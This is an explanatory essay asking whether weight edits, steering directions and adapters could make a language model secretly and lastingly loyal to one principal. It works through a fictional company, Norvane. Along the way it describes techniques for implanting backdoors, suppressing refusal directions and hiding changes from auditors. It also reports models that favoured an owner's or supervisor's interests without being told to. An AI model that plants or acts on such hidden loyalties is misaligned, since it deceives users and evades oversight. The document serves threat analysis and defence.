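# Can weight edits and adapters make an AI model broadly and lastingly loyal to someone?

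## What would a general, durable loyalty in a model's weights be?

A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency of an AI model to serve the interests of one particular person or organisation, which somebody deliberately gave it. People usually worry that an attacker will create one by poisoning the training data, that is, by slipping examples into the text the model learns from. But a model is stored as a file of numbers, and anyone who can write to that file can also change the numbers directly or add a few more. Researchers have used such methods to correct facts, shift a model's tone and make it refuse dangerous requests. To judge whether the same methods could produce a loyalty that shows up in many situations and outlasts later training, we first need to say what a loyalty in a file of numbers would be.

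### Weights, activations and training

A large language model reads a text and estimates what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, a few dozen in a typical model, and each layer adds something to them. One part of each layer, the attention mechanism, carries information between tokens, so that the vector for "she" can include information about the name it refers to. Another part, the feed-forward block, processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

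A model computes with weights and activations. The weights are billions of numbers, stored in large matrices, that stay the same whatever text the model processes. The activations are vectors that the model computes as it processes each text, so a request for a pump supplier and a request for a poem produce different activations. A loyalty that carries over from one conversation to the next must therefore be stored in the weights, or in something that the operator loads alongside them every time.

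Much of the work inside a layer comes down to one operation:

h′ = Wh + b

Here h is the input vector, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector called the bias, and h′ is the output vector. W determines how the output depends on the input, and b adds the same amount to the output for every input.

A model's weights start as random numbers. During training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. Some of this later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm encourages those that score well. Companies keep updating models in these ways after release, so a change someone makes today may be followed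 by much more training.

### Secret loyalties and their two dimensions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific person or organisation, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's short summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, makes explicit that someone must also have caused the loyalty intentionally.

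The definition excludes emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after training on a narrow set of bad examples, because it favours nobody in particular. It also excludes an allegiance that a developer writes into a public specification, since that is not secret and customers or regulators can object to it. An assistant's ordinary loyalty to its user doesn't qualify either. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to protect whoever had hired them, for instance by keeping a client's private limits from the other side in a negotiation. This kind of loyalty is open and legitimate, and the principal changes with each job.

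Suppose the principal is Norvane, a fictional company that makes water-treatment equipment for cities and factories. Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth describes when the model acts on its loyalty, ranging from a single narrow trigger fixed in advance to any opportunity the model finds by continuously assessing its situation. Action-space breadth describes which actions the loyalty can lead to, ranging from one the attacker specified to any the model judges useful.

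| Kind of change | When it activates | What follows | With Norvane as principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password backdoor | On one fixed string | One fixed response | A code word produces a set sentence in praise of Norvane |
| Narrow loyalty | Under set conditions, which may concern meaning | A set kind of action | City officials who ask about suppliers hear that Norvane is best |
| Password-triggered loyalty | On one fixed string | Whatever the model judges useful | After the code word, the model works for Norvane in any task |
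| Broad loyalty | Whenever the model sees an opportunity | Whatever the model judges useful | The model shades a tender here and a news summary there, and in most conversations does nothing |

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a loyalty towards one politician, which belongs in the second row. The last row is what Tom Davidson calls a non-password loyalty, a hidden goal that the model pursues all the time. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, he lists it among the three attacks that concern him most.

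A deployed product has already shown undisclosed behaviour tied to one person. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. In *Grok* (2025), Willison describes asking for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". In another user's run, it found its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced a long answer that drew on a range of sources. Grok did not search for Musk when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

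The system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation, did not mention Musk. xAI said the behaviour was unintended and not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". By the company's account, Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. If this account is right, the case falls outside the definition because nobody caused the behaviour on purpose. The behaviour was also poorly hidden, since users could read about the searches in Grok's reasoning. Still, Grok had learned who owned it, and when it lacked a view on a question, it gave Musk's opinions special weight without being instructed to.

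### What a broad loyalty requires of the model

A backdoor requires only that training strengthen a link between a pattern in the input and a certain output. The link works whether or not the model represents anyone's interests. Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, finds that a loyalty differs mainly in who decides the behaviour. The attacker chooses a backdoor's behaviour during training, but gives a loyal model only a goal, and the model has to work out how to pursue it in each situation.

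A legislator's aide might ask a model to summarise a draft law on factory wastewater. The request does not mention Norvane or contain any other string that would trigger loyal behaviour. A loyal model would need to represent Norvane as distinct from other companies and to represent its interests correctly. Those interests are easy to get wrong here, because stricter limits burden most manufacturers but bring business to a seller of filters. The model would then have to identify the summary as an opportunity to help Norvane and choose an action, perhaps giving the health evidence more room than the cost estimates, while estimating how far it could go before the aide noticed.

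Kwon argues that a broad loyalty may have no short trigger that flips the model's output, which is what some standard detection methods search for. But the list of plausible principals is finite, so Kwon suggests that auditors can test for them one by one. Also, if a model evaluates an opportunity to act on its loyalty but doesn't take it, that evaluation may still leave traces.

A commenter on Kwon's essay thought an attacker would have to add hardly any of this, because a current model has already learned who the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how a covert sympathiser would behave. The model would be less adept at acting for an invented union of pipefitters. Kwon agreed about the knowledge but maintained that the difficult part is creating a settled disposition to pursue the principal's interests. A weight change for a famous principal might therefore only have to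 connect things the model already contains, while one for Norvane, which appears in no model's training data, would also have to add the knowledge.

Experimental evidence supports the view that the abilities are already present. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models from eight laboratories whether a fictional company should cut an investment. A cut would raise current income, and in some versions the chief executive's bonus depended on that income. Two sentences in the system prompt told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and every version instructed it to be objective. On a scale from full funding to a full cut, putting the bonus at stake moved the recommendation 8.1 points towards cutting when the model reported to the chief executive and 4.3 points when it reported to the auditor. The difference between those shifts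 is statistically weak (p = 0.065). A follow-up on four of the models gave firmer evidence, with a shift of 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's own supervisor and 4.2 when it went to a colleague.

So the models identified an interest that nobody had asked them to serve and favoured it, with no change to their weights. The bias was modest, and three of the eight models showed no significant effect. The prompt also described the supervisor and the bonus rule, whereas a loyalty to Norvane would have to work in conversations that mention neither.

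Kwon concedes, crediting Fabien Roger, that the line between a learned association and a pursued goal is blurry, because a model can write a goal down as text and then act on it. A small weight change could therefore have wide effects if it taught the model a simple association that led it to consider, in its private reasoning, what would help Norvane. The model could then use its general intelligence to work out how to help and act accordingly.

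### Four tests

A change to the weights should pass four tests before it is called a general and durable loyalty. The test of *breadth* is whether the model serves the principal in situations and by means that the maker of the change never specified. If a model recommends Norvane's pumps however the question is worded but does not favor the company in a legal summary, it has learned a narrow response.

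*Sensitivity to context* means that the model favours Norvane when doing so would help Norvane, and otherwise behaves normally. A model that praised Norvane in a poem about the sea would fail this test, as would one that favoured Norvane's competitors equally. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an attacker tries to make a model loyal to Kim Jong Un and gets one that supports authoritarian regimes in general. Its author sees little evidence so far that such spillover would stop an attacker.

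The same essay explains why *survival of later training* should be tested. If a training run lasts a year and the attacker instils the loyalty in month nine, it must survive three months of legitimate training that may weaken it. *Concealment*, finally, applies to both the model's conduct and its weights. The loyalty should go unnoticed in ordinary use and under direct questioning, and an auditor who compares the suspect weights with a clean copy should not be able to tell what the change is for. Breadth makes concealment harder, because a model that acts for Norvane in more places gives people more chances to catch it. A model could achieve both only if it had good judgement about context.

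### Where a change sits, and what determined it

Three ways of changing a model without retraining all of it are relevant here. Locate-and-edit methods find the weights that store an association, usually in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, and apply a computed change to them. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes those blocks as editable memories, in which a pattern in the incoming vector retrieves stored content. Embedded steering takes a direction in the activations associated with a trait, often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts, and permanently changes the weights to push activations along that direction. LoRA, a common type of adapter, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, which is the product of two thin matrices.

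Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fit edited weights, adapters and steering vectors into one formula, an extension of the operation above:

h′ = (W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb)

Retraining a matrix can change W without restriction and may change b too. An adapter restricts ΔW to the product of two thin matrices, and a steering vector changes only b. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full matrix has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers, an adapter of rank 16 (one that can use 16 independent directions) has 131,072, and a steering vector has 4,096. The term ΔW·h varies with the text, but a steering vector adds the same Δb in every conversation, so any sensitivity to the situation has to come from how the rest of the model reacts to that addition.

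How a change is stored is separate from what signal determined its numbers, though discussions of these methods often confuse the two. The signal may be one stated association ("Norvane is the safest supplier"), a contrast between two sets of prompts, or thousands of examples of a character in action. Each of these can be stored in more than one way. *Steer2Edit* (2026) used a single dataset to extract steering vectors, train rank-1 adapters, and fine-tune entire models. Conversely, Xu and colleagues obtained steering vectors both by training on examples and by subtracting averages.

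An experiment on safety behaviour shows how much the training signal can matter. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had a Claude model write about 18,000 advice conversations and stories that exemplify the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave. They made a control set in nearly the same way from a handbook on careful work, with no values in it. They stored each set in small models in two ways, as a rank-4 adapter and as steering vectors whose strength varies from token to token. They then tested the models on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards) that had not appeared in training. Adapters and vectors from the values set made the models more resistant, while those from the control set, which had the same form and size, made them less resistant.

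Lowet and Kurzeja also subtracted the control version from the values version, and the result raised the defence's success rate against multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points. That was more than three times the gain from a plain refusal direction, which they computed from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. The two differed in how they were stored as well as in the signal they came from, because the refusal direction was a constant push while the trained vectors could adjust their strength to the text. As a side effect, the models refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests. General good conduct is also an easier target than allegiance to one company, since every assistant model has already been trained in it.

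A small set of trained parameters can store a surprising amount when the training signal is rich. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on how adaptation works, cites a result in which training one bias vector per layer was enough to match fully tuned reasoning models on mathematical benchmarks. So if a method fails to make a model loyal to Norvane, the size of the change isn't necessarily the reason. An edit of a single fact may change a matrix of nearly 17 million numbers even though it is based on only one sentence.

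## Can overwriting stored facts make a model loyal?

Locate-and-edit methods are the most direct way to write something into a model. If overwriting one association, such as "Norvane is the safest supplier", could create a loyalty, an attacker would need only a sentence and write access to the model's weights, with no poisoned training data. The methods rely on a specific account of how a model stores facts, which also shows what an edit can and cannot change.

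### A layer as a store of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they added noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made the model less likely to answer "Seattle", and restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought the answer back.

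Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At this token, restoring only the feed-forward blocks' contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that a feed-forward block in the middle layers works like a lookup table. The block has two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns a token's vector into a *key*. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a *value*, a vector that carries properties of the subject, such as being in Seattle. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the position where the model predicts the next word. To make the model say the Space Needle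 is in Paris, the editor changes W so that the same key produces a different value.

ROME first computes the key, k, by averaging over short texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches for a value, v, that makes the model likely to answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes W so that k retrieves v exactly, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible:

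W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, records which directions keys usually take. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

### What an edit does to every other input

The same formula gives the effect on any other key x:

W′x − Wx = s(v − Wk), where s = kᵀC⁻¹x / kᵀC⁻¹k

The vector v − Wk is the same for every input. Only the number s varies, and it measures how much x overlaps with the edited key.

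A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows this. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so the layer returns its input. The edited key is (1, 0) and its new value is (0, 1), so v − Wk is (−1, 1). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) as intended. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with the edited key, so its output doesn't change. The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its output shifts by 0.6 × (−1, 1), from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

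In a real layer, C makes the edit rely more on directions that ordinary text rarely uses. Suppose the edited key is (1, 1). If C is the identity matrix, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an overlap of 0.5. If ordinary keys are much larger along the first direction, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, the overlaps become 0.2 and 0.8, and the edit disturbs the common direction less and the rare one more.

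A single edit can only add more or less of one fixed vector, so it cannot push the model one way for a tender and another way for a news summary. Any such difference has to come from the earlier layers, which compute the keys, or from the later ones, which respond to the changed value.

Overwriting often works for facts. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own collection of false statements. After editing, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the correct answer was still more probable in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician". The edit did not change the field it gave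 for the physicist Robert Millikan.

### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. MEMIT minimises the total squared error over the old and new associations together, rather than requiring each new pair to hold exactly, and a setting determines how much weight the old ones get. It also divides the change among several layers (six in GPT-J). After 10,000 simultaneous edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one after another. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative method of this family.

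*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added a stricter safeguard. It uses 100,000 Wikipedia facts to estimate which keys to protect, finds the directions those keys hardly use, and confines the change to them. If the change stays entirely within those directions, the protected keys retrieve exactly what they did before.

In the small example, suppose the editor wants to protect the key (0.6, 0.8). The change can then respond only to the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to that key. Ignoring AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes, the edited matrix has rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). It still sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), and it returns (0.6, 0.8) unchanged. But it moves the unprotected key (0, 1), which the first edit had left alone, to (0.75, 0.25). A real layer has thousands of directions, so side effects can fall on more directions that the protected keys don't use.

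After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% took effect with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that long runs of edits can also make a model forget other facts.

All these methods are designed to change one answer and leave everything else alone. Broad loyalty would require changing the answers to many questions that never mention the principal. In fact editing, such changes count as failures, and AlphaEdit is built to prevent them.

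### Why a loyalty has no key

An editor could rewrite a fact about Norvane by attaching a new value to the key for "Norvane". The model would then call the company the safest supplier however someone phrased the question.

But a city official who asks which company makes safe pumps has not mentioned Norvane, so the question doesn't produce that key. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. To change what the model tells the official, the editor would have to attach "Norvane" to "the safest pump supplier", and then do the same for filters, valves and maintenance contracts. MEMIT could probably write hundreds of such associations, but the loyalty would still be narrow because it would consist of a long list of recommendations.

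The draft law on factory wastewater is a harder case, because the aide's request names neither Norvane nor any product, and "favour Norvane when it matters" isn't a property of any subject in the text. For a rank-one edit to produce this behaviour, an earlier layer would already have to compute a vector that points in roughly the same direction whenever Norvane stands to gain, and not otherwise. There is no reason to expect such a vector in a model that has never read about Norvane.

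The case is less clear for a famous principal. A model trained on a lot of text about a government may already represent something like "this would please them", and an edit could in principle use that representation as its key. No study in this section tested this.

An editor might also try to store only a reminder to consider Norvane's interests when reasoning. Its key would have to occur in almost every conversation, so the edit would affect almost all of them, including the poem about the sea. Anyone who read the reasoning could then notice the reminder.

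### Early evidence that edits do not spread

Two studies from 2023 suggested that editing a fact in a model mostly does not change the other facts that follow from it. If it did, a few well-chosen edits might still add up to broad loyalty.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model also updates the facts that depend on it. For example, an edit to the footballer Lionel Messi's team should also change the league the model gives for him. The researchers applied ROME, MEMIT and a third editor to models with up to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked, and only test questions that the model could answer correctly beforehand. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better, beating ROME by 29 points on a LLaMA model with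 7 billion weights.

Edits to facts about popular subjects were especially unlikely to carry over to the facts that logically follow from them. After ROME edits to GPT-J, accuracy on those implied facts was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. This is evidence that fame doesn't make a principal easy to edit in. A model may know more about a famous principal, but an edit would also need to change more connected facts.

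Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested edited models on questions that require chaining several facts, such as who is married to the British prime minister after an edit has changed who the prime minister is. GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the facts edited with ROME, but its accuracy on the chained questions fell from 40.5% before editing to 7.4% afterwards. Accuracy after editing rose to 19.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

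The lookup account may explain why writing out the steps helped. The name "Rishi Sunak" does not appear in the question, so the model may work out who he is only after the layers that would have retrieved his wife's name. Once the model has written his name, it can look him up like any other subject. Current models, which reason at length before answering, may therefore make better use of an edited fact than GPT-J did. But *ChainEdit* (2025) still calls logical consequences the most challenging category.

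*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also casts doubt on the "locate" half of the method. It argues that a successful edit does not show that the editor found where the model keeps the fact, because editing another layer might have worked as well or better. An auditor therefore can't assume that an attacker changed the layers most active in recalling facts about a company.

### How deeply do models believe what editors implant?

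In October 2025, Slocum, Minder and colleagues published a much more demanding comparison, *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a far larger model than those in the early studies. Nine were egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Five were subtler technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air. The other ten were invented or altered news items, five from before the model's training data ended and five from after.

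The researchers described each fact in several paragraphs, with background and consequences, and implanted it by three methods. For prompting, they had a Claude model write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one. For editing, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and wrote these into the weights with AlphaEdit. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on generated documents written as if the fact were true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They used 40,000 documents per fact, averaging about 500 tokens each, and mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

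Slocum and colleagues tested three things. For *generality*, they gave the model tasks that depended on the implanted fact but didn't mention it. One such fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and the tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. For *robustness*, they told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. For *internal representation*, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims.

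| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Good, except on egregious facts | Often collapsed under challenge | Probe mostly read the false claims as true |
| AlphaEdit | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Good, weaker on egregious facts | Mostly held, weaker on egregious facts | Probe mostly read the false claims as true |

AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Slocum and colleagues attribute this partly to the key, a vector that AlphaEdit takes from the last token of the subject. That vector also carries information about the earlier words in the sentence. When a claim includes enough context to make sense alone, the edit therefore attaches to the context as well as the subject. But the model can't connect a short claim, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%",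 with the other claims.

The fine-tuned beliefs had limits too. In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all the invented news dated after the training data ended and three of the five items dated before it. Claims about Norvane would be among the easiest to implant, because a model that has never heard of the company has learned nothing that contradicts them.

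The fine-tuned beliefs were also stored in the weights, in a LoRA adapter of rank 64, so the experiment doesn't show that changing weights directly fails where training succeeds. An adapter of rank 1 did much worse after one pass through the documents but performed strongly after ten. It made a rank-one change to each matrix it modified, the same form as a ROME edit, so the low rank itself was not the obstacle. Changing more matrices may help, since AlphaEdit changed only one layer.

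The methods also used very different amounts of information. Fine-tuning used about 20 million tokens on each fact, while AlphaEdit used a list of sentences. Slocum and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by giving AlphaEdit many rewrites of each claim, but this brought no consistent gain. Rewrites add little new information, however. When they fine-tuned a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, it answered direct questions about as well but applied the fact much less in related situations. The training material therefore made a large difference even though the form of storage stayed the same. Nobody ran the opposite comparison, in which an editor would store what the model learned from all 40,000 documents in a single layer. So the experiment shows that lists of edited sentences do not produce deep beliefs, but not how much of the failure comes from where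 AlphaEdit stores them.

Even a deeply held belief doesn't make a model loyal. Slocum and colleagues note that they implanted isolated facts, not values. A model that thoroughly believed Norvane's pumps were the safest would recommend them in a tender, and might also recommend them in a city's emergency plan, because it was trying to help the city. This could benefit Norvane, but the model would have no reason to slant its summary of the wastewater law in the company's favor, and it would report a Norvane safety scandal as readily as any other.

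Fine-tuned beliefs also tended to come up where they did not belong. Before Slocum and colleagues added countermeasures, a model trained on false claims about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug when giving advice on writing a novel. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this, as did training the model to associate the synthetic documents with a special tag. Asking the models whether they held any surprising beliefs often still revealed the implanted fact, probably because the documents kept describing it as surprising.

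### Can one edit shift a model's morals?

The best evidence for a broader effect comes from edits to behaviour. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the subject of a fact with a situation and the object with an action. In one scenario, a student is discussing a group project, and an edit makes the model choose either the good action, crediting the others, or the bad one, exaggerating the student's own part. Other edits change the model's verdict on an action from wrong to acceptable or the reverse.

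They assembled a benchmark, BehaviorBench, from ten sets of moral questions with 1,001 scenarios in all. They tested nine open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, with ROME, a restricted form of fine-tuning, and instructions in the prompt. They also tested prompting, which doesn't change the weights, on 20 proprietary models. ROME and fine-tuning reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, in both good and bad directions.

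To test for broader effects, Huang and colleagues made a single edit and then measured moral accuracy, the share of answers that matched the benchmark's labels, on other scenarios. They report extensive shifts across models and levels of difficulty, generally larger with ROME and fine-tuning than with prompting. This challenges the view that edits stay local. If one edit about crediting classmates can change answers about unrelated dilemmas, a change computed from a single association can have wide effects.

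But several things other than loyalty could explain the result. The edit may have made the model's conduct worse in general, as in emergent misalignment, which favours nobody in particular. BehaviorBench has no principal for the model to be loyal to, and moral accuracy cannot distinguish a model that has become selfish from one that has begun to favour a certain company.

The edit may also have damaged the model's ability to answer this kind of question. The benchmark's labels are balanced, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%. A fall from a high score towards 50% could therefore mean that the model had stopped judging the scenarios. A score far below 50%, or a rise after a benevolent edit, would be harder to explain as damage. A morally neutral edit of similar size and in the same question format would be a useful control, but Huang and colleagues don't describe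 one.

They did check for general damage in Llama 3 8B, and found little:

| Test | Before editing | After a malicious ROME edit | After a benevolent ROME edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.20% | 61.76% | 61.00% |
| NaturalQuestions (general knowledge) | 33.00% | 33.52% | 33.12% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.60% | 99.56% | 99.44% |
| NLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 85.20% | 84.56% | 84.48% |

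These scores, averaged over five edits, make it unlikely that the edits broke the model as a whole, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. BoolQ questions have only two possible answers, so 62% is not far above guessing. The 99.6% score in mathematics is surprisingly high for a small model told to reply with a bare number, so the test may have been too lenient to detect harm. A model could also keep its general abilities while losing its judgement on moral questions.

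The formula for a rank-one edit suggests another possibility, which is that questions in the same format about similar subjects may produce overlapping keys. Editing the answer to one would then shift the answers to all of them in the same direction, while answers about arithmetic would hardly change. This would look like a new moral character on the benchmark but might disappear in ordinary conversation. Testing the edited models on moral choices within longer tasks, without the benchmark's question format, would help to distinguish a change in character from an effect of overlapping keys.

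Testing whether the finding extends to loyalty would require editing one choice in Norvane's favour and then measuring whether the model favoured Norvane over its competitors in unrelated situations. Such an edit may well have less effect on other situations than a moral edit does, because the model has no general distinction between what helps Norvane and what does not. It already distinguishes good conduct from bad everywhere, and an edit that reverses one moral choice may only need to alter that distinction.

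## Can a steering direction written into the weights act as a loyalty?

Steering works directly on broad distinctions, such as good versus bad conduct. If a model had a direction in its activations for being on Norvane's side, someone could strengthen it and write the change into the weights.

### Finding a direction

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for brevity in the usual way. They gave a model prompts that call for long answers and prompts that ask for a very brief one, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. Then they averaged each set and subtracted:

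v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Dividing v by its length gives d, a direction of length one. Suppose the averages are (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. Then v is (2, 0) and d is (1, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same in both sets. Accidental differences between the sets remain in v. If the prompts that favour Norvane were all about pumps and the others were all about poetry, much of v would represent pumps.

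To steer the model, software adds a multiple of v to the activations at a chosen layer while the model generates text. The effect lasts only as long as that software runs, so a permanent change has to be made in the weights.

### What the weights can store

Each attention or feed-forward block computes what it adds to a token's running vector as h = Wz, where z is a vector inside the block and W is the block's output matrix. Glass and colleagues give the formula for strengthening or weakening a direction d in that contribution:

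W′ = W + a·d·dᵀ·W

Multiplying by z gives W′z = h + a·d·(dᵀh). The edit multiplies dᵀh, the component of h along d, by 1 + a and leaves the rest of h unchanged. A positive a amplifies the direction, a negative a suppresses it, and a = −1 removes it from W′z. To remove a direction completely, the editor has to change every matrix that writes to the running vector, including the one that supplies each token's initial vector.

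No change to the matrix W can produce the same push for every input, because a matrix's output depends on its input. A bias term can store such a constant push, as Xu and colleagues' formula showed. Llama models normally have no bias terms in these places, so an editor would have to add them. Glass and colleagues conclude that the weights cannot absorb a constant push, but they consider only matrices.

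The two operations do different things to a component of 2, 0 or −1:

| Operation | Starting at 2 | Starting at 0 | Starting at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify, a = 0.5 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Remove, a = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant push of 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose d runs from hostility to warmth towards Norvane. Amplifying the component along d makes a warm model warmer and a hostile model more hostile. A component of 0 stays at 0, so scaling cannot create a preference that the model doesn't already represent. Adding a fixed amount along d does create warmth when the component is 0, but it does so in every conversation.

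Glass and colleagues used scaling to suppress the refusal direction in five models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%, although ordinary fine-tuning later brought much of the refusal back. They also amplified brevity, which shortened answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61. The prompts in that test already asked for a brief answer, so the edit strengthened the model's response to an instruction. An attacker who wants a model to favour Norvane unprompted can't rely on such an instruction.

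### What a Norvane direction would leave out

A model that has never read about Norvane has no Norvane direction to amplify. An attacker could instead write prompts that describe the company and tell the model to favour it, then subtract the activations on neutral prompts from the activations on these. The resulting vector would probably mix the company's description, a salesman's tone and goodwill towards suppliers in general. Adding it constantly to the model's activations might make the model speak well of Norvane when the name comes up.

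The vector wouldn't help the model recognise opportunities, though. When the aide asks for a summary of the wastewater law, the model can't work out from warmth towards Norvane alone that strict limits would bring the company business. The vector also wouldn't give the model restraint, since it pushes just as strongly in the poem about the sea. Nor would it help the model choose how to favour Norvane, such as whether to shorten the section on costs or leave the summary alone.

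Even a narrow loyalty has a condition. Lamerton and Roger wanted theirs to activate only when a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if the user acted on them. A fixed vector cannot contain such a condition, so later layers would have to supply it by turning a constant inclination towards Norvane into action only when the conversation offers an opportunity. Whether this is realistic depends on how the effect of a fixed vector varies between texts, which researchers have tested for other traits.

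### How reliably a fixed push carries over

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two models. On several sets, steering made the intended answer less likely for almost half of the questions. Part of the variation depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors.

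Tan and colleagues also changed the instructions around each question to encourage or discourage the trait. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. The researchers see this as a problem because people want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. Loyalty to an unknown company is an extreme example of such behaviour.

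Newer work has not solved the problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 3% and 50% of the questions in a set, and that computing the vectors from more elaborate prompts did not clearly help. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether steering could make models acknowledge hints that had influenced their answers. It worked on Gemma 3 12B and carried over between several kinds of hint, but had no effect on Qwen 3.5 9B. If steering meant to make a model loyal to Norvane sometimes had the opposite effect, the model would sometimes act against Norvane.

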